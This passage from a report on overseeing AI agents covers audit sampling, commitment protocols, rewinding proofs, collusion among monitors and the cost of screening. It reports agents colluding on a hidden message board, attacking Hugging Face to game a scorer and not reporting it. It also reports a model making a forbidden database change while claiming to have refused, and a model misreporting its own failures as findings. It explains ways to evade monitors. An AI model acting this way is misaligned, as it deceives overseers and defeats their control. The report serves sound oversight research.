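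Harm that comes only from a combination of actions is even harder to find. At a 1% audit rate, the chance of selecting all three code changes that together leaked passwords is one in a million. The overseer can select whole sessions, or everything that happened in one project in a week, so that the reviewer sees related actions together. But this reduces the number of separate draws. If an agent takes ten bad actions in one session out of 1,000, reading 1% of sessions gives a 1% chance of finding any of them, compared with 9.6% for reading 1% of individual actions.

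### Committing to the records before the draw

These odds assume that the sample is drawn at random. An operator that picks the sample itself can leave out embarrassing records, and one that learns the selection early can rewrite the chosen records. If the auditor draws the sample alone, outsiders have to trust the auditor. The usual remedy is for the operator to fix every record with a cryptographic commitment before an unpredictable random number determines which records it must show.

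Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, present a protocol of this kind called NoCherry. They designed it mainly for the owners of private AI tests, who want to show that their questions are sound without publishing them all, but they also list compliance audits among its uses. Applied to action records, it would work as follows:

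1. The operator combines each record's hash with a secret random number and hashes the result. It signs the list of hashes, along with the audit rate and a name for the audit that both sides agreed beforehand.
2. It sends the list to several independent servers. Each notes the time of arrival.
3. A few seconds later, a randomness beacon publishes a new value. A beacon is a network of computers that jointly produce random numbers on a public schedule, and no one can predict the next number unless enough of the computers collude. Any server that receives the list too late has to reject it.
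4. A fixed formula combines the beacon's value with the list to select the records. Each server signs a receipt for the result, and anyone can repeat the calculation.
5. The operator opens the selected records, and the auditor checks them against the hashes. A selected record that the operator does not open counts as failed.

Because of the last rule, the operator gains nothing by withholding a selected record. The procedure also takes little computing time or storage. For 100,000 items, a laptop computed the commitments in 0.2 seconds, and the list takes up about 6.7 MB.

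An operator could still try to draw the audit sample more than once. Suppose it has 1,000 records, ten of them bad, and the audit rate is 10%. A single draw selects at least one bad record about 65% of the time, so the operator escapes about 35% of the time. Reordering the records changes the commitment and therefore the selection. The operator could secretly register five versions, look at all five selections, and show the auditor only a version whose selection misses every bad record. The auditor then catches the operator only if all five draws include a bad record, which happens about 12% of the time (0.65⁵). The operator's chance of escape rises to about 88%.

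Hidden draws also undermine deterrence. With a 10% audit rate and one bad record, the penalty has to be nine times the gain to make cheating unprofitable, but five hidden draws raise that to 99,999 times.

NoCherry limits this by having each server accept only one list per agreed name. The auditor decides in advance which servers' receipts it requires, so one honest server among them is enough to block a second version. The operator might also see an unfavourable selection, claim that a server had failed, and ask to start again under a new name. The auditor therefore asks the servers directly whether they hold a list under the old name. If they do, the operator must complete the audit with that list or fail. This is strict on honest operators too. In 140 trials with the better of two timing methods, 14 submissions did not reach all three servers in time, although the researchers had deliberately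 spread the arrivals by up to three seconds.

An operator that can obtain a second identity can still get a second draw under the protocol. The protocol also covers only the records on the list, so an email the operator never recorded can't be selected for audit. Karamuk and colleagues tested NoCherry with local servers and a live beacon, and have not yet reported results from real use.

An overseer that runs its own logging software doesn't need the beacon or the outside servers. It can draw the random numbers itself, as long as it does so after the records are final and the agents can't read the numbers beforehand.

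### Auditing by risk

An overseer can review riskier actions more often. Suppose simple rules flag 2,000 of the 100,000 actions as risky, and the overseer spends 800 of its 1,000 reviews on those and 200 on the rest. The chance of review rises from 1% to 40% for a flagged bad action and falls to about 0.2% for an unflagged one. This finds more bad actions as long as the rules flag them at a better rate than chance. However, an agent or operator that knows the rules can avoid being flagged and face only about one-fifth of the original chance of review.

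In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured both effects on a related problem. A client pays a provider to fine-tune a language model (train it further on the client's data) and wants to check that the provider did the agreed work. The provider commits to a record of every training step before the auditor chooses which steps to check. The auditor then reruns the steps with the most unusual figures and some of the others, chosen at random.

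In runs of 200 steps, the group with the most unusual figures contained 9 of the 15 steps in which the researchers had altered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, but only 1 of the 15 steps in which they had skipped the update. In two settings with altered learning rates, targeting cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% compared with uniform sampling, at the same 90% chance of selecting a bad step. In a setting where all the skipped updates fell outside the targeted group, targeting made the audit 38% longer.

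These savings are somewhat optimistic, because Xia and colleagues set the size of each audit using their knowledge of which steps were bad. A real auditor wouldn't know whether the risk signals had caught the fraud. The provider also reports the figures behind the ranking, so it could try to make a bad step look ordinary.

Choosing a share of the audits at random limits the damage when the signals fail and lets the overseer estimate how common violations are. Ameur and colleagues show that this estimate stays unbiased, even when audits target suspicious runs, if every run has a known, non-zero chance of audit and each audited run is weighted by the inverse of that chance. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) gives a small example from a manual check of an automatic scorer. For one model, reviewers read the 23 outputs that had looked most suspicious and a random 20 of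 the other 61, so each of those 20 counted as 3.05 outputs.

With 100,000 actions, the weights become very uneven. Each flagged record that the overseer reviews stands for 2.5 records, and each unflagged one for 490. If reviewers find 40 violations among the flagged actions and one among the unflagged actions, the estimated total is 100 + 490 = 590. Without that one unflagged violation, the estimate would have been 100. Such estimates are correct on average, but a single audit with so few unflagged reviews provides little information about what the rules miss.

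Random human audits worked well for estimating agents' overall success rates in tests by Ameur and colleagues, which compared four agents on a partly simulated benchmark. Correcting a model judge's verdicts with one fixed set of error rates produced errors of as much as 0.245 in the estimated success rates (on a scale from 0 to 1), and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 trials. Adding random human audits kept the average error for every agent below 0.003. Targeting the audits at the most uncertain runs improved the estimates only slightly over choosing runs uniformly at random. Success is common enough for a random sample to contain plenty of examples, which isn't true of serious violations.

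Overseers also tend to check audit results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear, which makes ordinary error margins misleading. Ameur and colleagues simulated an overseer who recalculated a standard 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true success rate every time in only 53.5% of the simulations. With a method designed for continuous monitoring, that figure rose to 99.5%, but the intervals were wider. The method's guarantee applies to one unchanged agent on independently chosen tasks, so the overseer has to start again whenever the model is updated.

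### Auditing what people understand

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes applying the same mixture of targeted and random selection to the people in charge of agents. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry that staff at AI companies approve agents' work that nobody there understands. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research or software, which may be the product of hundreds of agent runs, and questions the people responsible for it. They must explain, without an AI system's help, how it works and why they built it that way. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything.

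Auditors may choose work because it is important or new, or because there are signs that nobody reviewed it properly. Bodkin and colleagues recommend also choosing some at random, so that the company can follow trends. After a first look, an auditor may drop a case chosen for its apparent risk, but must complete the audit of any case chosen at random. Otherwise the auditor's judgement would influence which cases stay in the random sample.

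If the responsible staff fail to understand 25% of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 44 audits at a failure rate of 10%, and 90 at 5%. With only 17 audits, a 5% failure rate would go undetected 42% of the time. These numbers are small because the audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding, and they would be a poor way to find one bad piece of work.

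### One clean run doesn't clear an agent

Audits of records show what agents have already done. To estimate what an agent is likely to do before deploying it, companies commonly run it on a set of test tasks. The same agent can behave differently each time, so one clean run doesn't establish that later runs will also be clean.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT databases, usually repeating each task 8 or 16 times. After every run, a program compared the database with its original state to check whether the agent had made a harmful change outside its instructions. One task involved a change that needed a board's approval, which the agent was supposed to stop and wait for. At least one model from every family tested went ahead without approval in some of its runs.

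No model caused damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. In the first group of models, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage, and a single run of one of these would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. In a second group, which Khurdi had held back to confirm the results, the average was 57.5%, based on only five combinations. The most capable model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. A single run of that task would miss the problem 84% of the time, and it would take about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

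Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage in some runs and not others, so these rates don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. Deployment may require more testing than the rates suggest, since a rate far below 16% can still matter. An agent that does damage once in 1,000 runs would pass 100 tests in a row about 90% of the time. If a company then ran it 10,000 times a day, the agent would do damage about ten times a day.

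Repeating the test doesn't help if the reviewer looks at the wrong evidence. In 12 of its 16 runs on the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused. Anyone who graded those runs only from the transcript would have counted them as safe. Comparing the database before and after revealed the change. An overseer who samples action records would therefore benefit from storing the state of the affected system alongside the agent's messages, at least for actions that are hard to reverse.

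### When a few checks are enough

A small random sample is enough when a wrong result would require many separate errors. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) uses this property to check work by an untrusted AI model. The paper considers computations that put many questions to an outside source, such as a human expert or a database. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. Passing off a false output therefore requires falsifying more than that fraction of the answers, much as a producer who wants to hide one piece of erasure-coded data has to hide many.

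If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, s random checks miss them all with a probability of at most

(1 − ε)ˢ

so the number of checks needed is proportional to 1/ε. With 2/ε checks, the number that Chen and colleagues use, the chance of missing every wrong answer is below 14%. With 4.6/ε it is about 1%.

Suppose agents read 20,000 supplier contracts and report that more than half allow the supplier to raise prices. They labelled 13,000 contracts "yes" and 7,000 "no". For the conclusion to be false, at least 3,000 of the labels, or 15%, have to be wrong. A person who rereads 30 contracts at random would miss all of those errors less than 1% of the time. Rereading 30 would also be enough for 20 million contracts with the same proportions, but a narrower margin requires a larger sample. If the agents had labelled only 10,100 of the 20,000 contracts "yes", 100 wrong labels could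 be enough to reverse the conclusion, and the person would have to reread about 900 contracts for the same assurance.

Spot checks of the answers don't cover everything. The model could change an answer after learning which ones the checker wants to see, or report a conclusion that doesn't follow from its answers. In the more efficient of their protocols for robust computations, Chen and colleagues prevent this in four steps:

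1. The model, as the prover, carries out the whole computation and commits to the full list of questions and answers with a Merkle root.
2. It gives the checker a short cryptographic proof that the computation, run with those answers, asks exactly those questions and leads to the claimed output.
3. The checker chooses 2/ε positions at random, and the prover opens them with Merkle proofs.
4. The checker puts the same questions to the outside source and compares the answers.

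The checker consults the source only in the last step, so the number of expert judgements depends on ε and not on the size of the job. Unlike debate, the method doesn't rely on a second, truthful model, but it assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues give versions without that assumption, but these require more work from the checker.

Some questions depend on earlier answers. If the agents first sort the contracts by type and then ask different questions about each type, one early mistake can change everything that follows. Under the definition, this is a single wrong answer, because the later answers are correct for the questions actually asked. A computation isn't robust if one such mistake can change its final output, however many questions it includes.

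Claims of good conduct fail this test, since a single violation makes them false. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient protocol of this kind can work for all computations. They explain that if the output depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check all of them.

### Rewinding the model between questions

In October 2026, a group that includes two of the same researchers published a more efficient method in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026). Their method, which they call a rewindable interactive proof, relies on the ability of a checker who controls the computer running a model to save the model's state and restore it later.

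The checker lets the model finish its work, including a long encoded record of the computation, and saves a copy of its state. It asks for one entry in the record, restores the saved copy, and asks for another. The restored model has no trace of the earlier question, so it can't adjust its replies to fit each other. Its replies are as fixed as if it had written out the whole record in advance, so the checker doesn't need a Merkle root. The checker uses some of the entries to test that the output follows from the recorded answers. It also picks a few of the questions put to outside sources at random and asks them again.

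The guarantee does not depend on cryptographic assumptions and holds even against a model with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI is leading to closer scrutiny of such assumptions.

The experiment used a simple image task in which a small classifier predicts a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and reports whether most of the predictions match a proposed digit. About 30% of the predictions would have to change to reverse a typical result. The table gives the median resource use when the chance of accepting a false result is below one in a trillion.

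| Questions in the full computation | Questions the checker asks | Checker's time, compared with doing the computation directly | Prover's time, compared with doing the computation directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.2 times | 61 times |
| 67 million (2²⁶) | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of questions hardly changes as the computation grows by a factor of more than 250,000. The checker saves time only on very large jobs, and the prover takes about 60 times as long as the computation alone. Both results would be better in realistic use. In the test, the program looked up each guess in a stored table, which takes less than a billionth of a second. If every question instead required a language model to read a document, or a person to make a judgement, the questions would take up most of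 the time and the extra arithmetic would matter much less.

The experiment doesn't show that this kind of task needs the method. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that, for a plain majority, the checker could estimate the result without a prover by asking the classifier about a similar number of random sets of pixels. The same is true of the contracts. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, or when earlier answers determine later questions. The researchers also chose images for which the result was already fairly robust.

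Rewinding works only if the model cannot store anything outside the state that the checker restores. Otherwise, the model can keep track of the earlier questions, and the proof no longer guarantees anything. The model could do this with a note in a shared file, a message to another agent, or a request to a website that counts visits. An overseer would therefore have to cut off the model's tools and network connections during the questioning. Saving and restoring the state of a large model also takes time, which the cost figures do not include.

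### Agent tasks that could work this way

Random audits are best suited to large reading jobs that end in one overall conclusion. Agents might sort a million support tickets to find the most common complaint, or compare two versions of a product across thousands of user sessions. The conclusion has to hold by a clear margin, and the checker needs a way to verify a single answer, such as rereading one ticket. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough, and neither group has tested its method on actual agents' work.

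Chen and colleagues suggest that designers could make more tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This can protect a long computation from isolated mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking a single decision. Suppose 15 reviewers vote on whether an agent may delete a database, and ten have to approve. If all 15 should have refused, a false approval requires ten wrong votes, and checking three votes at random would expose a wrong one 98% of the time. But someone able to judge whether those votes were wrong could judge the deletion directly, which takes one review instead of three. Spot checks save effort only when a job contains far more questions than the checker has to sample.

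Robustness also protects only the final answer. Agents that correctly report what most of the 20,000 contracts allow could still email one to a competitor while working, and checking the labels would never reveal it. The overseer has to prevent such leaks separately, for example by giving the agents read-only access to the contracts and no way to send messages until the job is finished.

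## Collusion and shared blind spots

Audits, votes and challenges all depend on a checker noticing a violation and reporting it. The honest-challenger assumption requires only one checker to do both, so adding checkers can help, but only if they don't all fail on the same violation.

One reason a violation might go unchallenged is collusion, in which parties coordinate to let it pass. For example, a purchasing agent could place the $620 order after agreeing with the agent that reviews orders to approve each other's work. Correlated error has the same effect without any coordination. Five monitors might all pass the message that a customer "is at the oncology ward until noon" because all five look only for named illnesses. In either case nobody raises a challenge, however many challengers are on the list. Cutting off communication between agents can stop collusion, but it doesn't correct errors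 the monitors share.

### Why the number of checkers can mislead

Suppose five checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same fault with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. Then 10% of all faults lie in the blind spot, and nobody catches any of them. Each checker also misses one in nine of the remaining faults, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss a fault is therefore

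0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 10%

| Checkers | All miss a fault, if independent | All miss a fault, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 10.0% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 10.0% |

In a log with 1,000 faults, five independent checkers would let through less than one on average. The five with a shared blind spot would let through 100, about as many as 1.4 independent checkers would. The blind spot also makes majority votes less accurate. If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 89% of the time with this blind spot.

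An overseer who runs five copies of one model as monitors is probably in a similar position. The copies have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so they tend to miss the same kinds of fault. Because output varies between runs, a second run can catch a fault that the first missed by chance, but more runs won't catch a fault that the model misses every time. An attacker on a ledger can inflate the count of challengers with false identities, and an overseer who counts 100 copies of one monitor as 100 challengers also inflates the count, without anyone cheating.

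### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

Agents must communicate to plan together, so an overseer might try to prevent collusion by running each one in a sealed environment, but this isolation can fail. The tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test were meant to be isolated from each other. METR found that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board over about five days, including the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

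The agents had separate environments, but they left each other messages through an internal service that the environments shared. Agents had already communicated through the same service in late June, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI then worked on a security flaw that had given agents administrator access, switched to a fresh copy of the service, and approved new runs on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again within about a day. Separate environments are therefore not enough to establish isolation. The overseer also has to check every service they share, and check again after each repair.

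Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They used the board mostly to work out how to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would search their transcripts for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Very few agents objected. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Their reasons for not reporting the attack included that it wasn't their task and that they saw no way to do it. Some raised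 the problem on the board instead.

However, one agent refused to take part in the attack. Another asked the board whether to email a researcher for access to data, then dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would manipulate someone outside the test.

These figures don't measure how often a group of monitors would fail, because the agents' job was to pass a hacking test and their original instructions did not ask them to watch each other. METR's transcripts also cover mainly agents that used the board, so the 90% figure doesn't cover the thousands that never found it or ignored it. But hundreds of agents joined the same attack within hours, and about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model. An overseer who had counted them as hundreds of independent chances of an honest report would have been badly wrong.

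The incident also shows how collusion and correlated error can overlap. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context, possibly because the sender and reader ran on the same model or similar ones. Copies that tend to reach the same conclusions need few messages to coordinate, and perhaps sometimes none. Better records would not have prevented the communication. Brömme acknowledges that outside commitments could only have made later changes to captured records easier to detect.

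The investigators faced a version of the same problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the transcripts. Sol, a public OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face and described it as if it were a routine test. The first copy of Sol to review the case did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. A second copy suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. A reviewer can produce the same report whether it is colluding with an agent or merely shares its assumptions. METR saw no sign that either copy was lying, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

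### Evidence that models share errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors may coincide more often among AI systems than among people. It considers a plan in which AI agents research whether the next, more capable model is safe to deploy. Because these agents share weights, training data and training methods, their mistakes are likely to be related.

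In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, agents produce ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing an aim of its own. All ten papers may rely on the same theory of how models behave. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were would be about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that error would make every paper misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%. Checking the papers one at a time may not reveal this, because each could be sound on its own stated assumptions. The mistake is to treat the papers as independent when combining their evidence. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods, including debate, don't handle this problem well. They argue from reasoning and examples, and don't measure how often AI and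 human errors coincide.

There is more direct evidence that models favour their own work, and using a more capable judge may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and could increase it. This bias matters because even the best models' work can fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

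*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round of Epoch's tests in which the model GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Another copy of Astra reviewing the report might well accept the finding for the same reason that the first copy wrote it.

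These results are about judging the quality of work, and judging conduct may be different. A model that overrates its own reports could still recognise an unauthorised payment by another copy of itself. An overseer would have to test for that separately.

### Defences and their limits

Few defences work against both collusion and shared blind spots:

| Defence | Effect on collusion | Effect on shared blind spots |
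|---|---|---|
| Different model families | May make coordination harder | Helps where the families miss different things |
| Random assignment | Helps while colluders are a minority | None |
| Sealed verdicts | Prevents copying and pressure during a vote | None |
| Rewards for reporting | Can divide the colluders | None |
| Planted faults | Can expose checkers that approve everything | Reveals blind spots for the kinds of fault planted |
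| Human-reviewed share | Can expose violations that colluders passed | Helps where people notice what models miss |

A model family is a group of models that one developer trains in broadly the same way. In the five-checker example, adding 100 more copies would leave the combined miss rate at 10%. Adding one checker from another family could cut it to 2% if that checker missed 20% of the faults in the first family's blind spot. If it missed 60% of them, the combined rate would be 6%. Some overlap between families' blind spots is likely because developers train on much of the same public text. Two models from one company may add less variety than they seem to, and both OpenAI models that METR identified took part in the Hugging Face attack. Using another company's model can also mean giving it access to private records.

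Random assignment makes it harder for an agent to arrange a friendly review. The overseer draws the checkers after the agent's records are final and keeps their identities secret, because an agent that can link a request to a particular checker can target that checker. Suppose 20 of 100 checkers are colluding. If an agent can choose three of them as its reviewers, its violation will always pass. If the overseer draws three at random, the chance that all three are colluders is 0.7%. With 90 colluders, however, the chance is 73%. An agent can also try to influence whichever checker it gets, even one with no other outside contact, because the checker has to read what the agent wrote.

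Sealed verdicts, like the hashed votes in the TRUST system, prevent checkers from copying each other or giving in to a visible majority. But sealing doesn't stop checkers who agreed on a verdict beforehand. They can even enforce the agreement by privately showing each other the secret numbers behind their commitments, which proves how each of them voted. Sealing also doesn't stop lazy checkers, who can guess "no violation" and nearly always be right when violations are rare.

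A reward for reporting can turn colluders against each other. If five parties split a gain of $1,000 equally, any of them would profit from reporting the others for more than $200, provided the informer escapes punishment. Large conspiracies are easier to break this way because each member's share is smaller. But a generous reward also makes it profitable to stage a violation and report it.

Rewards may work less well on copies of one model, because the copies are likely to respond to the same offer in the same way. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident also risked or gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. Giving agents a way to report and telling them to use it may therefore matter more than a reward. This would at least have removed two of the reasons agents gave for not alerting anyone, though METR's findings don't show how many would then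 have done so.

Planted faults can reveal a shared blind spot if the overseer records which faults each checker misses as well as how many. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 100 planted faults. If their errors are independent, they should have about four misses in common. With the blind spot in the earlier example, they would have about 11.

Comparing checkers in pairs isn't always enough, because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a group can be correlated even when no pair is. Suppose there are four equally common types of fault, and three checkers with these weaknesses:

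| Type of fault | Checker 1 | Checker 2 | Checker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| B | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| C | Catches | Misses | Catches |
| D | Catches | Catches | Misses |

Each of the three checkers misses half of the faults, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as independent checkers would. But all three miss that same quarter, twice the 12.5% that independence predicts. The overseer therefore has to count the faults that all three miss. The results also depend on which faults are planted. If a copy of the monitoring model invents them, it may leave out the kinds of violation that the model doesn't recognise.

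People can find violations that no model recognises by reading a random share of the records that every model approved. Suppose 100,000 actions include 1,000 violations, and the five monitors miss 100 of them. If people read 1% of the approved records and recognise 80% of the violations they see, they have a 55% chance of finding at least one. After three such batches, the chance is 91%. Finding even one can help a lot, because the overseer can then search the log for similar violations.

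However, 80% may be too optimistic. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. If people recognise only 20% of the violations that the monitors miss, their chance of finding one in a batch falls to 18%. Human reviewers also share biases with each other, and they can end up reading too quickly because the agents produce so much work.

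### When dishonest parties are in the majority

A majority vote fails once most of the voters collude. A fraud proof can still work, but it adds a delay and requires honest parties to get identical answers. *Game of Coding* proposes another approach for cases where most of the parties may be dishonest but want to be paid.

The main results concern repetition coding, in which a collector gives the same computation to several parties and combines their answers. Standard coding theory assumes that dishonest parties will do as much damage as they can, so it requires an honest majority. Without one, the dishonest parties can make the collector reject every answer. But if the collector pays only for accepted answers, they have a reason to keep their false answers close enough to the honest ones to be accepted.

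A simplified example shows how this can limit the damage. Suppose the correct result is 100, and rounding puts honest answers between 99 and 101. The collector accepts the answers only if the highest and lowest differ by no more than 4, then uses their midpoint as the result. If the one honest party reports 101, the dishonest parties can go no higher than 105, which gives a result of 103. This limit is the same with one dishonest party or 50, because every accepted answer must be within 4 of the honest one.

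*Game of Coding* models the collector and the adversary as players in a game. It finds that the collector has a non-zero chance of recovering the data even when most parties are dishonest. The equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, also stays the same as the number of dishonest parties grows, so an attacker gains nothing by adding false identities.

A non-zero chance may still be small, and the results depend on the adversary wanting its answers accepted. An adversary that only wants to stop the system can still submit wildly different answers and force a rejection. Agents willing to give up their own scores for a group's aims might also accept a rejection that helped the group. *Game of Coding* separately treats cases where the adversary's strategy is unknown, and it leaves several problems open.

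The approach also works best for answers that can be nearly right, such as an estimate of how many support tickets mention late deliveries. Whether an agent had permission to delete a database is a yes-or-no question, so the collector has no small error to tolerate. Payment also can't correct a blind spot that all the parties share. If they all honestly run the same model and get 120 when the correct answer is 100, the collector will accept 120 and pay them all.

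## What combined checks cost and what they miss

Since every kind of checker has blind spots, an overseer will usually combine several. For a batch of N actions, the total cost is roughly

cost = N(r + s + c) + (p + f)Nh + Dg + Ww

| Part of the formula | What it pays for | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Nr | Recording every action | Actions |
| Ns | An automatic screen that reads every record | Actions |
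| Nc | Challengers' reading | Actions |
| pNh | Close review of a random share p, at h per review | Actions, at a fixed audit rate |
| fNh | Review of the share f that the screen flags | Actions, mostly through false alarms |
| Dg | The referee's work on D disputes, at g each | Disputes |
| Ww | W hours of waiting, at w an hour | Held actions and the length of each hold |

Only the referee's cost depends on the number of disputes. Fraud proofs keep that cost small but don't reduce the other costs. Outsiders may pay for the challengers' reading on a public ledger, but the overseer pays for it inside one company.

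### What automatic screening costs

*Exstill* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut the cost of screening for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) from 23.7% of the cost of running the model to about 1%. In the newer design, a probe (a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed) checks all traffic and passes only what it flags to a stronger classifier. In tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a similar pairing resisted attacks better than a small classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation.

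Agents' actions are harder to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage screen for its coding agent, Claude Code. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, so it stops 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reasons only about actions the first flagged, which cuts false alarms to 0.4%. But it also clears some actions it should have stopped, which raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

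Zhang and colleagues measured how much selective auditing reduced token use in two simulated multi-agent systems. In the first, an outside attacker tried to talk the agents into revealing the key to a store of secrets. In the second, a compromised agent tried to get another agent to destroy a data store under the pretext of maintenance. Each system had ten attack runs and ten harmless runs. Under selective auditing, a language model audited only the actions picked out by lightweight rules, before those actions took effect. Compared with auditing every action, this cut average token use per run by 82% in the first system (from 72,200 to 13,100) and by 86% in the second (from 27,300 to 3,800). Both methods caught all 20 attacks with no false alarms.

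Savings would probably be smaller in ordinary work, where agents often have legitimate reasons to delete files or handle secrets, and each such action could trigger an audit. The measured savings came mostly from harmless runs, in which the rules triggered only one audit in the first system and none in the second. Catching ten out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%. On the recorded workplace tasks, selective auditing caught fewer harmful runs than full auditing did. Its detection rate was 72.8%, up from 37% before a language model tuned the rules and the audit instructions on examples of past failures.

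The auditing model sometimes refused to assess a record because of harmful material in it. On the workplace tasks, it refused 15 of 347 requests. In one case, it refused because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and it stopped refusing once the researchers removed that word. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as detections, and 14 of the 59 detections were based only on refusals. Without them, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is safer, but a person then has to judge the record without the model's help.

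Counting only the auditor's tokens can understate how many tokens auditing adds. In *AgentPrivArena* (2026), which tests how well agents protect private data, auditing roughly doubled the tokens used per task, but the auditor accounted for less than a quarter of the total. Most of the increase came from the agent itself, which had to process a longer context because it included the auditor's notes.

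### Reading a run once for many later checks

After an incident or a policy change, an organisation may want to check thousands of old runs against a new rule. Rereading every run for every rule is expensive. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) proposes reading each run only once. A "writer" model that hasn't seen any of the rules turns the run into a short factual account of what the agent did. Later, a "reader" model checks each new rule against that account alone. The paper calls the account a ledger, but it is unrelated to distributed ledgers.

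They tested this on 900 runs from three benchmarks, with eight sets of rules. They measured accuracy by how often the reader rated a run that broke a rule as more suspicious than one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. On four sets of rules, a 12-billion-parameter reader did significantly better with narrative summaries of about 1,100 tokens than with the full runs. On the other four, there was no significant difference. The summaries helped with some rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned. On one benchmark's rules of this kind, the reader scored 0.777 with summaries and 0.706 with full runs, while a 31-billion-parameter model scored 0.713 with full runs.

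On the benchmark with the longest runs, writing a summary takes about 32,000 tokens and each later check about 2,100, while rereading the full run takes about 30,000 per check. Using a summary therefore takes slightly more tokens than rereading for one check, fewer for two, and about a fifth as many for eight. The saving depends on rules arriving one at a time. When Nagarajan and colleagues put ten rules into a single request, rereading the full run was about as accurate as using a summary and took about as many tokens.

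The summaries also lose facts. Narrative summaries kept the recipient, amount or file next to the action for 71% of the 611 actions that involved one. Another format reduced ten purchases to one line and dropped an amount needed to check a spending rule. On runs in which agents operated a computer, summaries scored 0.770, compared with 0.896 for full runs, because the evidence lay in long files and command outputs. Summaries also did worse on rules about what a message said. For example, a summary of the courier email might record the request for afternoon delivery but omit the mention of Ms Okafor's chemotherapy.

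If the writer left out a breach, every later check would miss it, no matter how many different models performed the checks. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep the original runs and have a person read them before any serious decision. They haven't tested agents that try to make the writer leave something out.

### A worked example with 100,000 actions

Suppose an overseer has 100,000 action records. An automatic screen catches 80% of faults, people audit a random 1%, and challengers catch half of all faults. These rates are assumptions, and so is the simplification that people recognise every fault they read. The prices are also assumed, but most are based on published figures:

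- **One automatic check:** 4,500 tokens of input and 500 of output. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a monitor that read every step used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, about 90% of them input.
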